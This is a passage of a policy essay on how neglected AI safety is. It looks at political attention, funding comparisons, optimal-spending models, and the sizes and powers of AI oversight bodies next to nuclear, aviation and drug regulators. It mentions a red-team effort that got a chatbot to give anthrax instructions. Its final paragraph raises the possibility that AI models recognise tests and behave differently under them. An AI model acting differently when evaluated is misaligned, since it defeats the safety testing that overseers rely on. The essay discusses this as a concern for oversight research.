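No category is specific to catastrophic risk. Testimony about it probably falls under general governance or national security, which together had 109 House witnesses. If a fifth of them discussed catastrophic risk, that would be about 22 people in nine years, or 8% of the total. One fifth is a guess, and national security hearings also cover military uses of AI and competition with China.

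The same report lists 30 major AI policy events of 2025. By a generous count, five concern severe risks or the safety of advanced models, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols. Four concern children or sexual images, including lawsuits over AI companions after a teenager's suicide. About nine promote AI or protect it from regulation. The list is weak evidence because it reflects an editor's choice of headlines, but it also suggests that catastrophic risk gets a small share of political attention.

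Jobs and data centres are closer to most voters' lives than a loss of control over AI. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. The March edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten also oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who strongly oppose one. Because data centres need planning permission, opponents can object at planning meetings, while people who fear a loss of control have no obvious place to raise their concerns.

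Polls show more concern about catastrophic risk when people can rate several issues as important. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents to the same poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

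"Human control" may mean different things to different people. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of Americans said they were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Some of that misuse could be catastrophic, such as the release of an engineered virus, but respondents may also have been thinking of fraud or surveillance.

Voters who rank AI highly may not be thinking of extinction either. In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but 25% of all voters thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so make up about a third of the 6% who put AI in their top two. Rounding makes that fraction very uncertain, but it is close to the 27% among all voters, so people who rank AI highly seem hardly more likely than anyone else to expect extinction.

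Total political attention to AI can grow without benefiting work on catastrophic risk. Suppose Congress spends 100 hours a year on AI hearings, of which 8 concern catastrophic risk. If disputes about data centres add another 100 hours, catastrophic risk still gets 8. It may get less if the new hearings take up the same committees' time.

### Does attention belong in R?

R should include only resources that replace work a newcomer would otherwise do, measured in units that can be added together. Political attention replaces some of that work, but it also makes other work more valuable and can cause some to fail entirely.

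#### When the issue is already on the agenda

Some advocates introduce politicians to an issue, and this work becomes less valuable as more politicians hear about it. Suppose 500 congressional offices could hear the case for preventing a loss of control over AI, and 100 have already heard it. An advocate who picks an office at random has an 80% chance of reaching a new one. Once 400 offices have heard the case, the chance is 20%, so the next meeting is worth a quarter as much. In practice, advocates can avoid offices that have already heard the case, but they will still run out of new ones.

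Introducing the issue to offices is less valuable once they have learned about it, whether from advocates or from the news. Other kinds of advocacy don't lose value in the same way. An advocate can now ask the 400 informed offices to sponsor a bill, which would have been pointless before.

Some funders worry that advocates also compete for staffers' time, so that one group's meeting takes another group's slot. This probably happens in a busy week. Over a longer period, a meeting may raise interest enough that advocates get more time overall. Representative Bill Foster, for example, spoke at a demonstration of AI risks organised by the Center for AI Policy and has since attended other events on AI safety.

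#### When a window is open

Attention makes a prepared proposal more valuable. Suppose a safety bill has a 1% chance of passing in an ordinary year and a 10% chance when a policy window is open. A drafter who raises either chance by a tenth of its value adds 0.1 percentage points in the ordinary year and 1 point during the window, ten times as much. Counting attention as part of R would suggest that the drafter is less useful during the window.

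The advantage shrinks if more people work on the bill during the window. If three times as many do and returns are logarithmic, the next drafter is worth 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, times as much as in the ordinary year. This crowding does belong in R, because the other drafters do work the newcomer would otherwise do.

Nobody knows when strict AI legislation will become politically feasible. In the discussion that accompanied Jain's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI more salient. Jain compared the situation to abortion, where earlier polls had not shown how sharply opinion would turn against the Republicans once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If opinion on AI can change that quickly, it makes sense to write a bill while few people are interested, so that it is ready when it has a chance of passing.

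#### When the attention is hostile

Attention can also mobilize opponents or make an issue partisan. Suppose a safety bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100, where two parties hold 50 seats each. While the issue gets little attention, the bill has 30 votes from one party and 18 from the other, so an advocate who can win over three legislators gets it passed. Then the issue becomes prominent and one party makes it a campaign theme. The bill now has 38 votes from that party and 2 from the other. The same advocate can only raise the total from 40 to 43, so the bill fails.

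American opinion on AI risk shows some signs of splitting along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals now have that worry, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans consider AI's risks very serious.

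The split has not yet reduced support for the issue much, because conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023. Similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a priority, and 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, as Labow notes. The risk is that legislators start to oppose safety rules because the other party proposed them.

President Trump has already used his attention to AI to resist regulation. He ordered the task force against state laws and has opposed a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. This makes new federal rules harder to win, but it also creates new work. For example, campaigning against a ban on state AI regulation is worthwhile only when somebody is trying to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban from a spending bill.

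#### Why adding attention to dollars fails

Suppose AI governance has $100 million a year. Someone decides that politicians' attention is worth another $50 million and puts R at $150 million. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar should then be worth two-thirds as much as before, whatever it pays for. The worked cases give very different results:

| Next piece of work | Actual value, compared with before | Value if attention adds $50 million to R |
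|---|---|---|
| An introductory meeting, after 400 of 500 offices have heard the case | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Drafting a bill during a policy window | 10 | 0.67 |
| Winning three votes for a bill that has become partisan | 0 | 0.67 |

A different price from $50 million wouldn't help, because no single price can produce all three values of a quarter, ten and zero. Adding any positive amount to R lowers 1/R, so it can't represent attention that makes work more valuable.

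Adding a dollar value for attention to R would also count some effort twice. If a campaign spends $1 million to get a hearing, R already includes that money as advocacy spending, so adding the value of the hearing would count the campaign's work again. The value of an hour of attention also depends on whose attention it is, because a committee chair can schedule a vote and a new member usually cannot.

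It is better to keep attention out of R and include it in tractability:

value of the next unit = a × k/R

Here a is 1 in ordinary conditions, 10 for the drafter during the window, and 0 for the advocate whose bill has become partisan. Each kind of work needs its own estimate of a. For introductory meetings, a would be 0.25 if offices learned about the issue from the news. If they learned about it from advocates whose past work is already in R, also setting a to 0.25 would count the crowding twice.

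Political attention changes the value of governance work more directly than that of alignment research. It may bring alignment researchers public grants, but their experiments work equally well without it. A sudden rise in attention therefore strengthens the case for governance work mainly for people who can act before it fades. Someone who needs two years of training to be useful in policy should give little weight to current political attention.

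## Few resources compared with what

The $1.85 billion that Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026 is a lot for a charity and very little for a technology company, so people usually judge the sum by comparing it with a yardstick, such as spending on climate change. Such comparisons can support three different claims:

- Neglectedness is 1/R, so it depends only on the resources already at work.
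- A ratio, R ÷ Y, shows how those resources contrast with a yardstick Y.
- A shortfall, R* − R, is the gap between those resources and an ideal level R*.

Climate change has an enormous shortfall but very low neglectedness. The world spent about $2.1 trillion on it in 2025 but will need at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, according to Climate Policy Initiative (2026). The shortfall of $4.1 trillion is over 2,000 times what Manifund's funders expect to give. But an extra $1 million would increase climate spending by only one part in 2.1 million, compared with one part in 1,850 for AI safety funding. A pond that needs one lifeguard and has one is the opposite case, with no shortfall and an R of only 1.

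### Spending on building AI

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is 390 to 400 times Manifund's figure. The comparison is loose because Amazon's total includes warehouses, and safety researchers use some of the new data centres.

The ratio of safety funding to AI spending can change even when nothing has changed in AI safety. In October, Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The cut made safety funding look slightly larger by comparison, but it didn't reduce the amount of work safety researchers had to do.

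A ratio can move in the opposite direction from neglectedness. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of capabilities researchers grows by 30–40% a year, while the technical safety workforce grows by 21%. At those rates, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher rises by 7–16% in a year, while neglectedness, measured as 1/R, falls by 17%.

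The ratio matters more if safety progress depends on safety's share of resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, customers and safety research, which gets 5% in the reference case. How much the company learns about safety depends on that share, which could be realistic if larger models take more computing power to study. Some proposals also set targets as shares. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligence, and Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

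But even in such a model, a worse ratio doesn't make the next safety dollar more valuable. Suppose progress equals k × ln(R/Y) = k × ln(R) − k × ln(Y). A larger Y means less progress, but the next dollar is still worth k/R. If progress is instead proportional to the square root of R/Y, quadrupling Y halves the value of the next dollar, because each dollar now raises R/Y by less. Faster AI development may increase the danger or bring it closer, but that is a reason to do more of both alignment and governance.

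### Other causes

If spending on one cause is compared with spending on another, both figures are values of R. The comparison can help a donor choose between the causes, provided that they are similar in importance and tractability. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, which compares AI safety with military spending, states this assumption. Its argument would fail if 10% more military spending cut military risk by 10%, while 10% more spending on AI safety cut AI risk by only 0.1%.

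The two figures should also count the same kind of money. The $2 trillion for climate includes $332 billion that households spent on things like electric cars, heat pumps and small solar installations. Philanthropy is the better comparison for a donor. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024. That is 6 to 10 times what Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026, whereas total climate finance is over 1,000 times that amount.

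Staff comparisons have the same problem. One commenter on the 2025 headcount suggested comparing it with the number of people working on climate change. Another objected that the government's definition of "green jobs" includes jobs outside research.

### Large technical projects

The headcount's author replied with a list of historical projects, compiled using ChatGPT with web search. It put the Apollo programme at about 400,000 FTEs, the ITER fusion experiment at about 5,000, the Human Genome Project at about 3,000 and Newton's work on the law of gravitation at one. The author concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. The first commenter thought a few thousand might be enough, but considered having too few people much worse than having too many.

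The Apollo figure is about right for the programme's peak. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports 376,700 contractor employees in 1965 and 36,000 NASA staff in 1966, about 413,000 in total. Some of the NASA staff worked on projects other than Apollo, and many contractor employees were building rockets rather than doing research.

The Human Genome Project figure counts everyone who shared authorship of the paper that described the finished sequence, more than 2,800 researchers according to NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Describes Finished Human Genome Sequence* (2004). The project lasted 13 years, and they did not all work on it full time throughout. If each contributed four full-time years on average, the project had about 860 FTEs at any one time, which is not far above the 604 technical FTEs in the 2025 headcount. Compared with the same project, alignment can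 therefore look badly understaffed if we count authors, or close to adequately staffed if we count FTEs.

The comparison with Apollo also gives very different results for people and for money. Apollo's peak workforce was about 380 times the 1,093 people in the 2025 headcount. The Planetary Society puts the cost of Apollo at $264 billion in 2019 dollars, an average of $22 billion a year from 1961 to 1972. That is about 39 times what Manifund's funders gave in 2025. Part of the gap arises because the workforce figure is a peak and the spending figure is an average, and part because the 2025 funding figure leaves out what AI companies spend on safety themselves.

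A past project is a good guide to the ideal level of resources only if the new problem needs similar work. NASA first estimated that Apollo would cost about $20 billion, and it ended up spending nearly that much, because its engineers knew roughly what they had to build. Nobody knows enough about what alignment requires to draw up a similar budget for it.

### An estimate of optimal spending

The economist Charles Jones tries to calculate the ideal level in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In this model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a fixed period. They should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do them as much good if they consumed it, which gives:

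s/(1−s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income they spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk that remains. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by a fraction of 1%, η is that fraction. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If η is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

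For the full calculation, Jones needs to know how fast the risk falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1−φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that money can remove. A larger α means that spending works better. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline also gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

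| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

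One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now." Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, used Jones's result to estimate that funding is too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The factor depends on which spending target is compared with which funding total. One per cent of GDP is about 550 times what Manifund's funders gave in 2025 and 170 times what they expect to give in 2026, while Jones's average of 8.1% of GDP is about 1,400 times the 2026 figure.

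Other economic work also supports high spending. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without relying on the value of future generations. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates of that risk. But this figure assumes that the sacrifice would guarantee a good outcome, and nobody can currently offer that guarantee.

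Judith Chevalier questioned Jones's value of life in a published reply, *Existential AI risk* (2025). Jones's value comes from risks such as car crashes, where a country's spending mostly protects its own citizens. Money that prevents extinction protects everyone, so countries are tempted to let others pay. Chevalier looked at US spending on asteroid defence, which has the same problem. She roughly estimated that about $3 billion reduced the chance of losing the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would use over the same horizon.

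Putting that value of life into Jones's baseline would make the optimal spending zero. Jones shows that spending is worthwhile only if its effectiveness multiplied by people's willingness to pay is more than about 1. This product is 3 in the baseline, so a tenfold lower value of life reduces it to 0.3. But low spending on asteroids may show only that governments neglect rare disasters, as Chevalier recognises, so it is better evidence of how much governments will spend than of how much they should.

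The estimate is even weaker on what the money would achieve. Jones has no data on how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, and tries a wide range of values instead. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* worried that $100 billion a year might do more harm than good, since many people in the field already think others in it are making things worse. Jones's equation rules this out, because it assumes that risk can only fall as spending rises. Another commenter noted that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the value Jones places on a life. That comparison matters to a donor choosing between causes, but Jones asks how much Americans should pay to protect themselves.

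Jones's curve also conflicts with the formula for neglectedness, 1/R. With the baseline numbers, doubling spending from $1.85 billion to $3.7 billion a year would lower the value of the next dollar by only about 0.04%. Under the logarithmic returns that 1/R assumes, the same doubling would halve that value. An argument that uses both Jones's shortfall and 1/R therefore relies on incompatible assumptions about diminishing returns.

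### Comparing the two fields

None of these yardsticks can show whether alignment or governance is more neglected. If A is spending on alignment, G is spending on governance and the same yardstick Y applies to both, then:

(A/Y) ÷ (G/Y) = A/G

Dividing two fields' funding by the same yardstick doesn't change the ratio between them. Suppose alignment has $300 million a year and governance has $200 million. The table compares these sums with several yardsticks. The lobbying, project and regulator figures are made up.

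| Yardstick for alignment | Yardstick for governance | Alignment's ratio | Governance's ratio | Field that looks more neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building AI, $730 billion | Building AI, $730 billion | 1 to 2,433 | 1 to 3,650 | Governance, by 1.5 times |
| Climate philanthropy, $15 billion | Climate philanthropy, $15 billion | 1 to 50 | 1 to 75 | Governance, by 1.5 times |
| Building AI, $730 billion | AI companies' lobbying, $400 million | 1 to 2,433 | 1 to 2 | Alignment, by about 1,200 times |
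| A research project, $600 million | Nuclear and medicines regulators, $4 billion | 1 to 2 | 1 to 20 | Governance, by 10 times |

With these budgets, alignment looks more neglected whenever its yardstick is more than 1.5 times as large as the one for governance, so someone who can choose both yardsticks can get either ranking. The ranking is no more meaningful when the yardsticks seem natural, as they often do because alignment researchers work alongside the people who build AI and governance advocates argue with lobbyists.

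Estimating the optimal level of spending separately for each field would help to compare them. Jones's model has only one kind of spending, so it cannot be used to decide how to divide the money between laboratories and lawmakers.

### When a comparison helps

Opponents' spending is a special case because it can affect what the next dollar achieves. Suppose a campaign's chance of success equals its share of all the money spent on both sides. If each side spends $200 million, another $1 million raises the campaign's chance by about 0.12 percentage points. If opponents instead spend $2 billion, or only $20 million, the same $1 million adds about 0.04 points. In this model, extra money helps a campaign most when both sides spend the same amount, so being heavily outspent is a reason to expect less from the next dollar.

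A large contrast in resources can also be a sign that easy opportunities remain. When a few hundred people study systems that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars building, they probably haven't tried every simple experiment. Apollo's contractor workforce grew tenfold in five years, which suggests that such a field could also grow quickly. But NASA drew on an existing aerospace industry and on universities, so the comparison applies best to work that engineers outside AI safety already know how to do.

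Funders' unmet requests are more direct evidence of neglectedness. According to Manifund, in September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million to start and expand AI safety organisations, and published a list of initiatives it wants to fund. SFF is offering a prize of $5–20 million to whoever gets leading AI companies to start inspecting each other for security risks. A funder makes such offers when it wants the work done and has not found enough people to do it. Someone choosing between alignment and governance can learn more from comparing such requests in each field than from knowing that spending on both is small next to Amazon's budget.

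## AI oversight bodies compared with regulators of other hazards

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) compared the "tiny" US division that assesses new AI models with the US road safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Such comparisons make AI governance look badly neglected, though how badly depends on what the figures are divided by. A body's legal powers can also matter more than its budget.

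### What each AI body may do

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before their release if the developers agree. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four of the institute's experts, with the help of thousands of automated prompts, got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The institute tells developers about such failures so they can fix them. It cannot demand access to a model, delay a release or fine anyone, and developers don't tell its researchers how they trained their models.

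Agreements can break down for reasons unrelated to the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days. The British government has shown little interest in giving it legal powers. Clark (2025), answering a parliamentary question about such powers in *AI Security Institute*, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. That approach suits a diagnostic tool in a hospital better than a model that could be dangerous before anyone has bought it.

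The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it tests models by agreement and develops voluntary standards. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). In September he asked leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will check that they do.

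The EU AI Office has much stronger powers. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model without the developer's consent, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 matches the $16.3 billion of the first half, the maximum fine based on that year's revenue would be nearly $1 billion.

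| Body | Tests by agreement | Standards | Can demand information | Can restrict a model | Can fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Voluntary | No | No | No |
| CAISSI | Yes | Voluntary | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office, for the Commission | Yes, and without agreement | Oversees a voluntary code that helps developers follow binding law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the EU doesn't require developers to get approval before they release a model. By contrast, a company needs permission before it runs a nuclear reactor, puts a new type of airliner into service or sells a new drug.

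### Staff and budgets

The New York Times puts the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute at roughly 100. The institute itself lists more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy, so 100 is a cautious figure. The 2025 headcount listed 75. According to ABC News, the institute's annual budget is about eight times CAISSI's $10 million, or roughly $80 million. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises another £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) but doesn't say over how many years. Spread over three years, it would raise the annual budget by about two-thirds.

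CAISI's staff numbers are harder to find. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives the centre a base of $11 million and lists 82 full-time equivalents (FTEs) and $56 million for all of NIST's AI work in 2026. That is an average of about $683,000 per FTE, at which $11 million would support about 16 people. The true number could easily be twice as high, because the centre may spend less than average on computing and contracts.

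The European Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff, but one of its roughly six units works on AI safety, while the others cover areas such as innovation, robotics and compliance. If the units were equal in size, about 20 people would work on safety. The Commission set up the office with €46.5 million from existing budgets, which is not an annual figure.

The next table adds four older regulators: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Their figures are rounded and date from 2025 and 2026. The third column contains estimates.

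| Body | All staff | Staff on the most severe hazards | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 100 | 50–100 | $80 million |
| CAISSI | 16 (estimate) | 11 | $10 million |
| EU AI Office | 125 | 20 | Not published separately |
| NRC | 2,800 | 1,700, on reactor safety | $970 million |
| FAA | 45,000 | 7,500, on aviation safety | $1.8 billion for safety |
| FDA | 16,500 | No clear division | $7 billion |
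| ONR | 700 | Most of them | $140 million |

Most of the FAA's 45,000 staff direct air traffic or maintain its equipment, so counting them all would make its oversight look six times as large as it is. The AI bodies' totals also need to be narrowed to relevant staff. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd 2025) lists the British institute's subjects as including cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, which covers some crimes that aren't catastrophic, such as fraud with a cloned voice. At CAISI, NIST would spend about $11 million of a requested $16 million increase on testing AI systems for abilities, weaknesses and security threats. If the same share of CAISI's existing 16 staff do this work, that is 11 people.

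### Staff per firm or site

The first comparison divides each regulator's staff by the number of firms or sites they oversee. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that six frontier developers joined an accord with the White House, so six is a reasonable count of AI firms. The NRC's reactor staff oversee about 54 power plant sites, and ONR's staff oversee about 35 nuclear sites. The FAA's safety staff oversee roughly 7,000 airlines, charter operators and repair stations, and the FDA's staff oversee about 275,000 registered facilities.

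- NRC: 1,700 ÷ 54 ≈ 31 per site
- ONR: 700 ÷ 35 = 20 per site
- UK AI Security Institute: 100 ÷ 6 ≈ 17 per developer
- CAISSI: 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7 per developer
- FAA: 7,500 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 1.1 per firm
- FDA: 16,500 ÷ 275,000 = 0.06 per facility

Measured by staff per firm, AI oversight looks well staffed. The UK AI Security Institute has almost as many people per firm as the country's nuclear regulator, and even CAISI has more than twice as many as the FAA.

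This happens mainly because there are few frontier developers. A repair station may have a dozen mechanics, whereas Olson counted more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies. The British institute has about one employee for every 110 at those companies. The number of firms also depends on which ones the rules cover. The EU's rules apply to many more than six providers, and if there are 30, the AI Office's 20 safety staff come to 0.7 per provider, fewer than the FAA has per firm.

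A site is a better unit for measuring oversight work in nuclear power than in AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, whereas an AI developer can train several models at once and run copies in dozens of data centres. The number of new models might therefore be a better measure for AI. Counting models would make the AI bodies look smaller relative to their workload, since each developer releases several a year.

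### Budget per dollar of revenue

Dividing by revenue avoids treating a repair shop and an AI company as equals. Suppose the six developers earn $100 billion a year from AI, with Anthropic's recent sales making up about a third of that. American nuclear plants generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year, worth $35 billion at $45 per megawatt-hour. US airlines take in about $250 billion a year, and Americans spend nearly $4 trillion a year on FDA-regulated products.

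| Body | Calculation | Budget per $1,000 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | $970 million ÷ $35 billion | $28 |
| FAA safety staff | $1.8 billion ÷ $250 billion | $7.20 |
| FDA | $7 billion ÷ $4 trillion | $1.75 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $80 million ÷ $100 billion | $0.80 |
| CAISSI | $10 million ÷ $100 billion | $0.10 |

CAISSI, which was ahead of the FAA and FDA on staff per firm, is now behind them by factors of 72 and 18. The British institute is behind the FDA by a factor of only about two, although it is responsible for protecting a much smaller country.

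ONR is left out because many of the sites it regulates sell no electricity, including some that only store waste or are closing down. The nuclear figure also depends on the price of power, and AI revenue is growing so fast that a fixed budget shrinks relative to it every month.

The gap is even larger when CAISI's budget is compared with investment. Stanford HAI reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, so CAISI's budget is less than four cents per $1,000 invested. But that total includes funding for products such as shop chatbots and accounting software, which need little attention from a body that looks for weapons risks.

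### Budget relative to expected harm

People who worry about extinction will care most about the third comparison:

budget per expected death = yearly budget ÷ (chance of a catastrophe each year × deaths it would cause)

Jones's baseline is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone over ten years, or about 0.1% a year. Among 340 million Americans, that is 340,000 expected deaths a year. CAISI's $10 million therefore comes to about $29 per expected death.

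Around 350 people die in American civil aviation each year, so the FAA spends about $5 million on safety staff per death. If each of 95 nuclear reactors had a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that killed 1,000 people, the expected toll would be about one death a year, and the NRC spends nearly $1 billion a year. Smoking kills about 480,000 Americans a year, so the FDA, which also regulates tobacco, would spend only about $15,000 per death even if its whole budget went to tobacco.

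The next table shows how many times larger each American regulator is than CAISSI. A number below 1 means that CAISSI is ahead.

| Measure | NRC | FAA safety staff | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 97 | 180 | 700 |
| Staff per firm or site | 12 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Budget per dollar of revenue | 280 | 72 | 18 |
| Budget per expected death | 35 million | 170,000 | 500 |

The last row exaggerates the gap because it counts only the aviation deaths that still occur after a century of regulation. If unregulated flying would kill 20 times as many people, the FAA's figure falls to about $260,000 per death, which is still almost 9,000 times CAISI's $29.

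Lower estimates of AI risk don't close the gap either. For CAISSI to match the FAA's $5 million, the chance of extinction would have to be about 1 in 170 million a year. At one in a million, CAISSI would still be behind by a factor of about 170. Because the measure leads to nearly the same conclusion at any probability, it depends almost entirely on the size of the population. It would also justify enormous budgets for other remote extinction risks. And it assumes that regulators' budgets should rise in proportion to expected deaths, though the FDA's tobacco figure shows that they don't.

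### Testing the argument from comparison

The argument for calling AI oversight neglected goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced AI is at least as dangerous as reactors, aircraft or medicines.
2. The regulators of those hazards are about the right size.
3. AI needs oversight of a similar size, after adjusting for the size of the industry or the danger.
4. AI oversight bodies are far smaller than that.
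5. So AI oversight is neglected, and an extra dollar for it would do an unusual amount of good.

Anyone who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously will probably accept the first premise. The second, that existing regulators are the right size, is more doubtful. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently, after years of complaints that the agency made nuclear power slow and expensive. Critics accuse the FDA both of approving drugs too slowly and of approving them too easily. If the NRC is twice as large as it should be, a target for AI oversight based on its size should be halved. Matching the FDA would leave AI oversight too small if the FDA itself is too small.

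These regulators also took decades to reach their present size, and often grew after accidents. Congress created the agency that became the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. It strengthened the FDA in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. A fairer comparison for a three-year-old AI institute might be the Aeronautics Branch of the US Commerce Department, which began licensing pilots and aircraft in the 1920s. But aviation regulators could learn from crashes because each one killed only a tiny fraction of humanity, whereas an AI regulator that grows only after the worst accident may be too late.

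The third premise leaves out the routine work that regulators do. FAA staff renew certificates for existing operators, and FDA staff review generic versions of drugs already on sale. If only a fifth of the FAA's safety work resembled the assessment of a new and poorly understood machine, its $7.20 per $1,000 of revenue would fall to $1.44. That would still be 14 times CAISI's figure, so routine work would explain much of the gap but not all of it.

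The fourth premise is true of public bodies, though they don't do all the work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain's wider AI assurance sector, which includes private testing firms, has created 12,500 jobs. Most of those jobs probably have little to do with catastrophic risk. Still, some outside testers can do part of a public body's work, and the British institute's free testing software, Inspect, makes it cheaper for them to start. In aviation, the FAA similarly lets manufacturers' employees carry out some checks on its behalf.

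Comparisons of regulators' budgets should also account for who pays. Industry fees cover nearly all of ONR's costs, most of the NRC's and about half of the FDA's. Taxes on tickets and fuel pay for much of the FAA. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year. A fee of 0.1% on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise that much. The funding gap between CAISI and older regulators therefore partly reflects the lack of such a fee, and Congress could close it by law without any donations.

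The comparison supports the claim that public oversight of AI is small, especially in the United States. The inference from that claim to the fifth premise is the weakest step in the argument.

### Aviation as a model for AI

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI rules be as rigorous as the FAA's. Developers would have to put models through technical testing and audits, and could not release ones that did not meet high safety standards. Anthropic's accompanying proposals would let the government "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Amodei also cited the rules for cars and drugs as examples to follow. According to Huamani, Amodei argued that all these technologies are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly.

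The proposal is more about powers than size. A hundred FAA-style officials who can keep a model off the market may prevent more harm than a thousand who can only ask to see it. But aviation tests work because engineers know a lot about how aircraft fail, and because aircraft don't behave differently when tested. The British institute is studying whether AI models recognise tests and change their behaviour. If they do, an approval could give false confidence. More inspectors running the same tests wouldn't help, and developing better tests would require alignment research.

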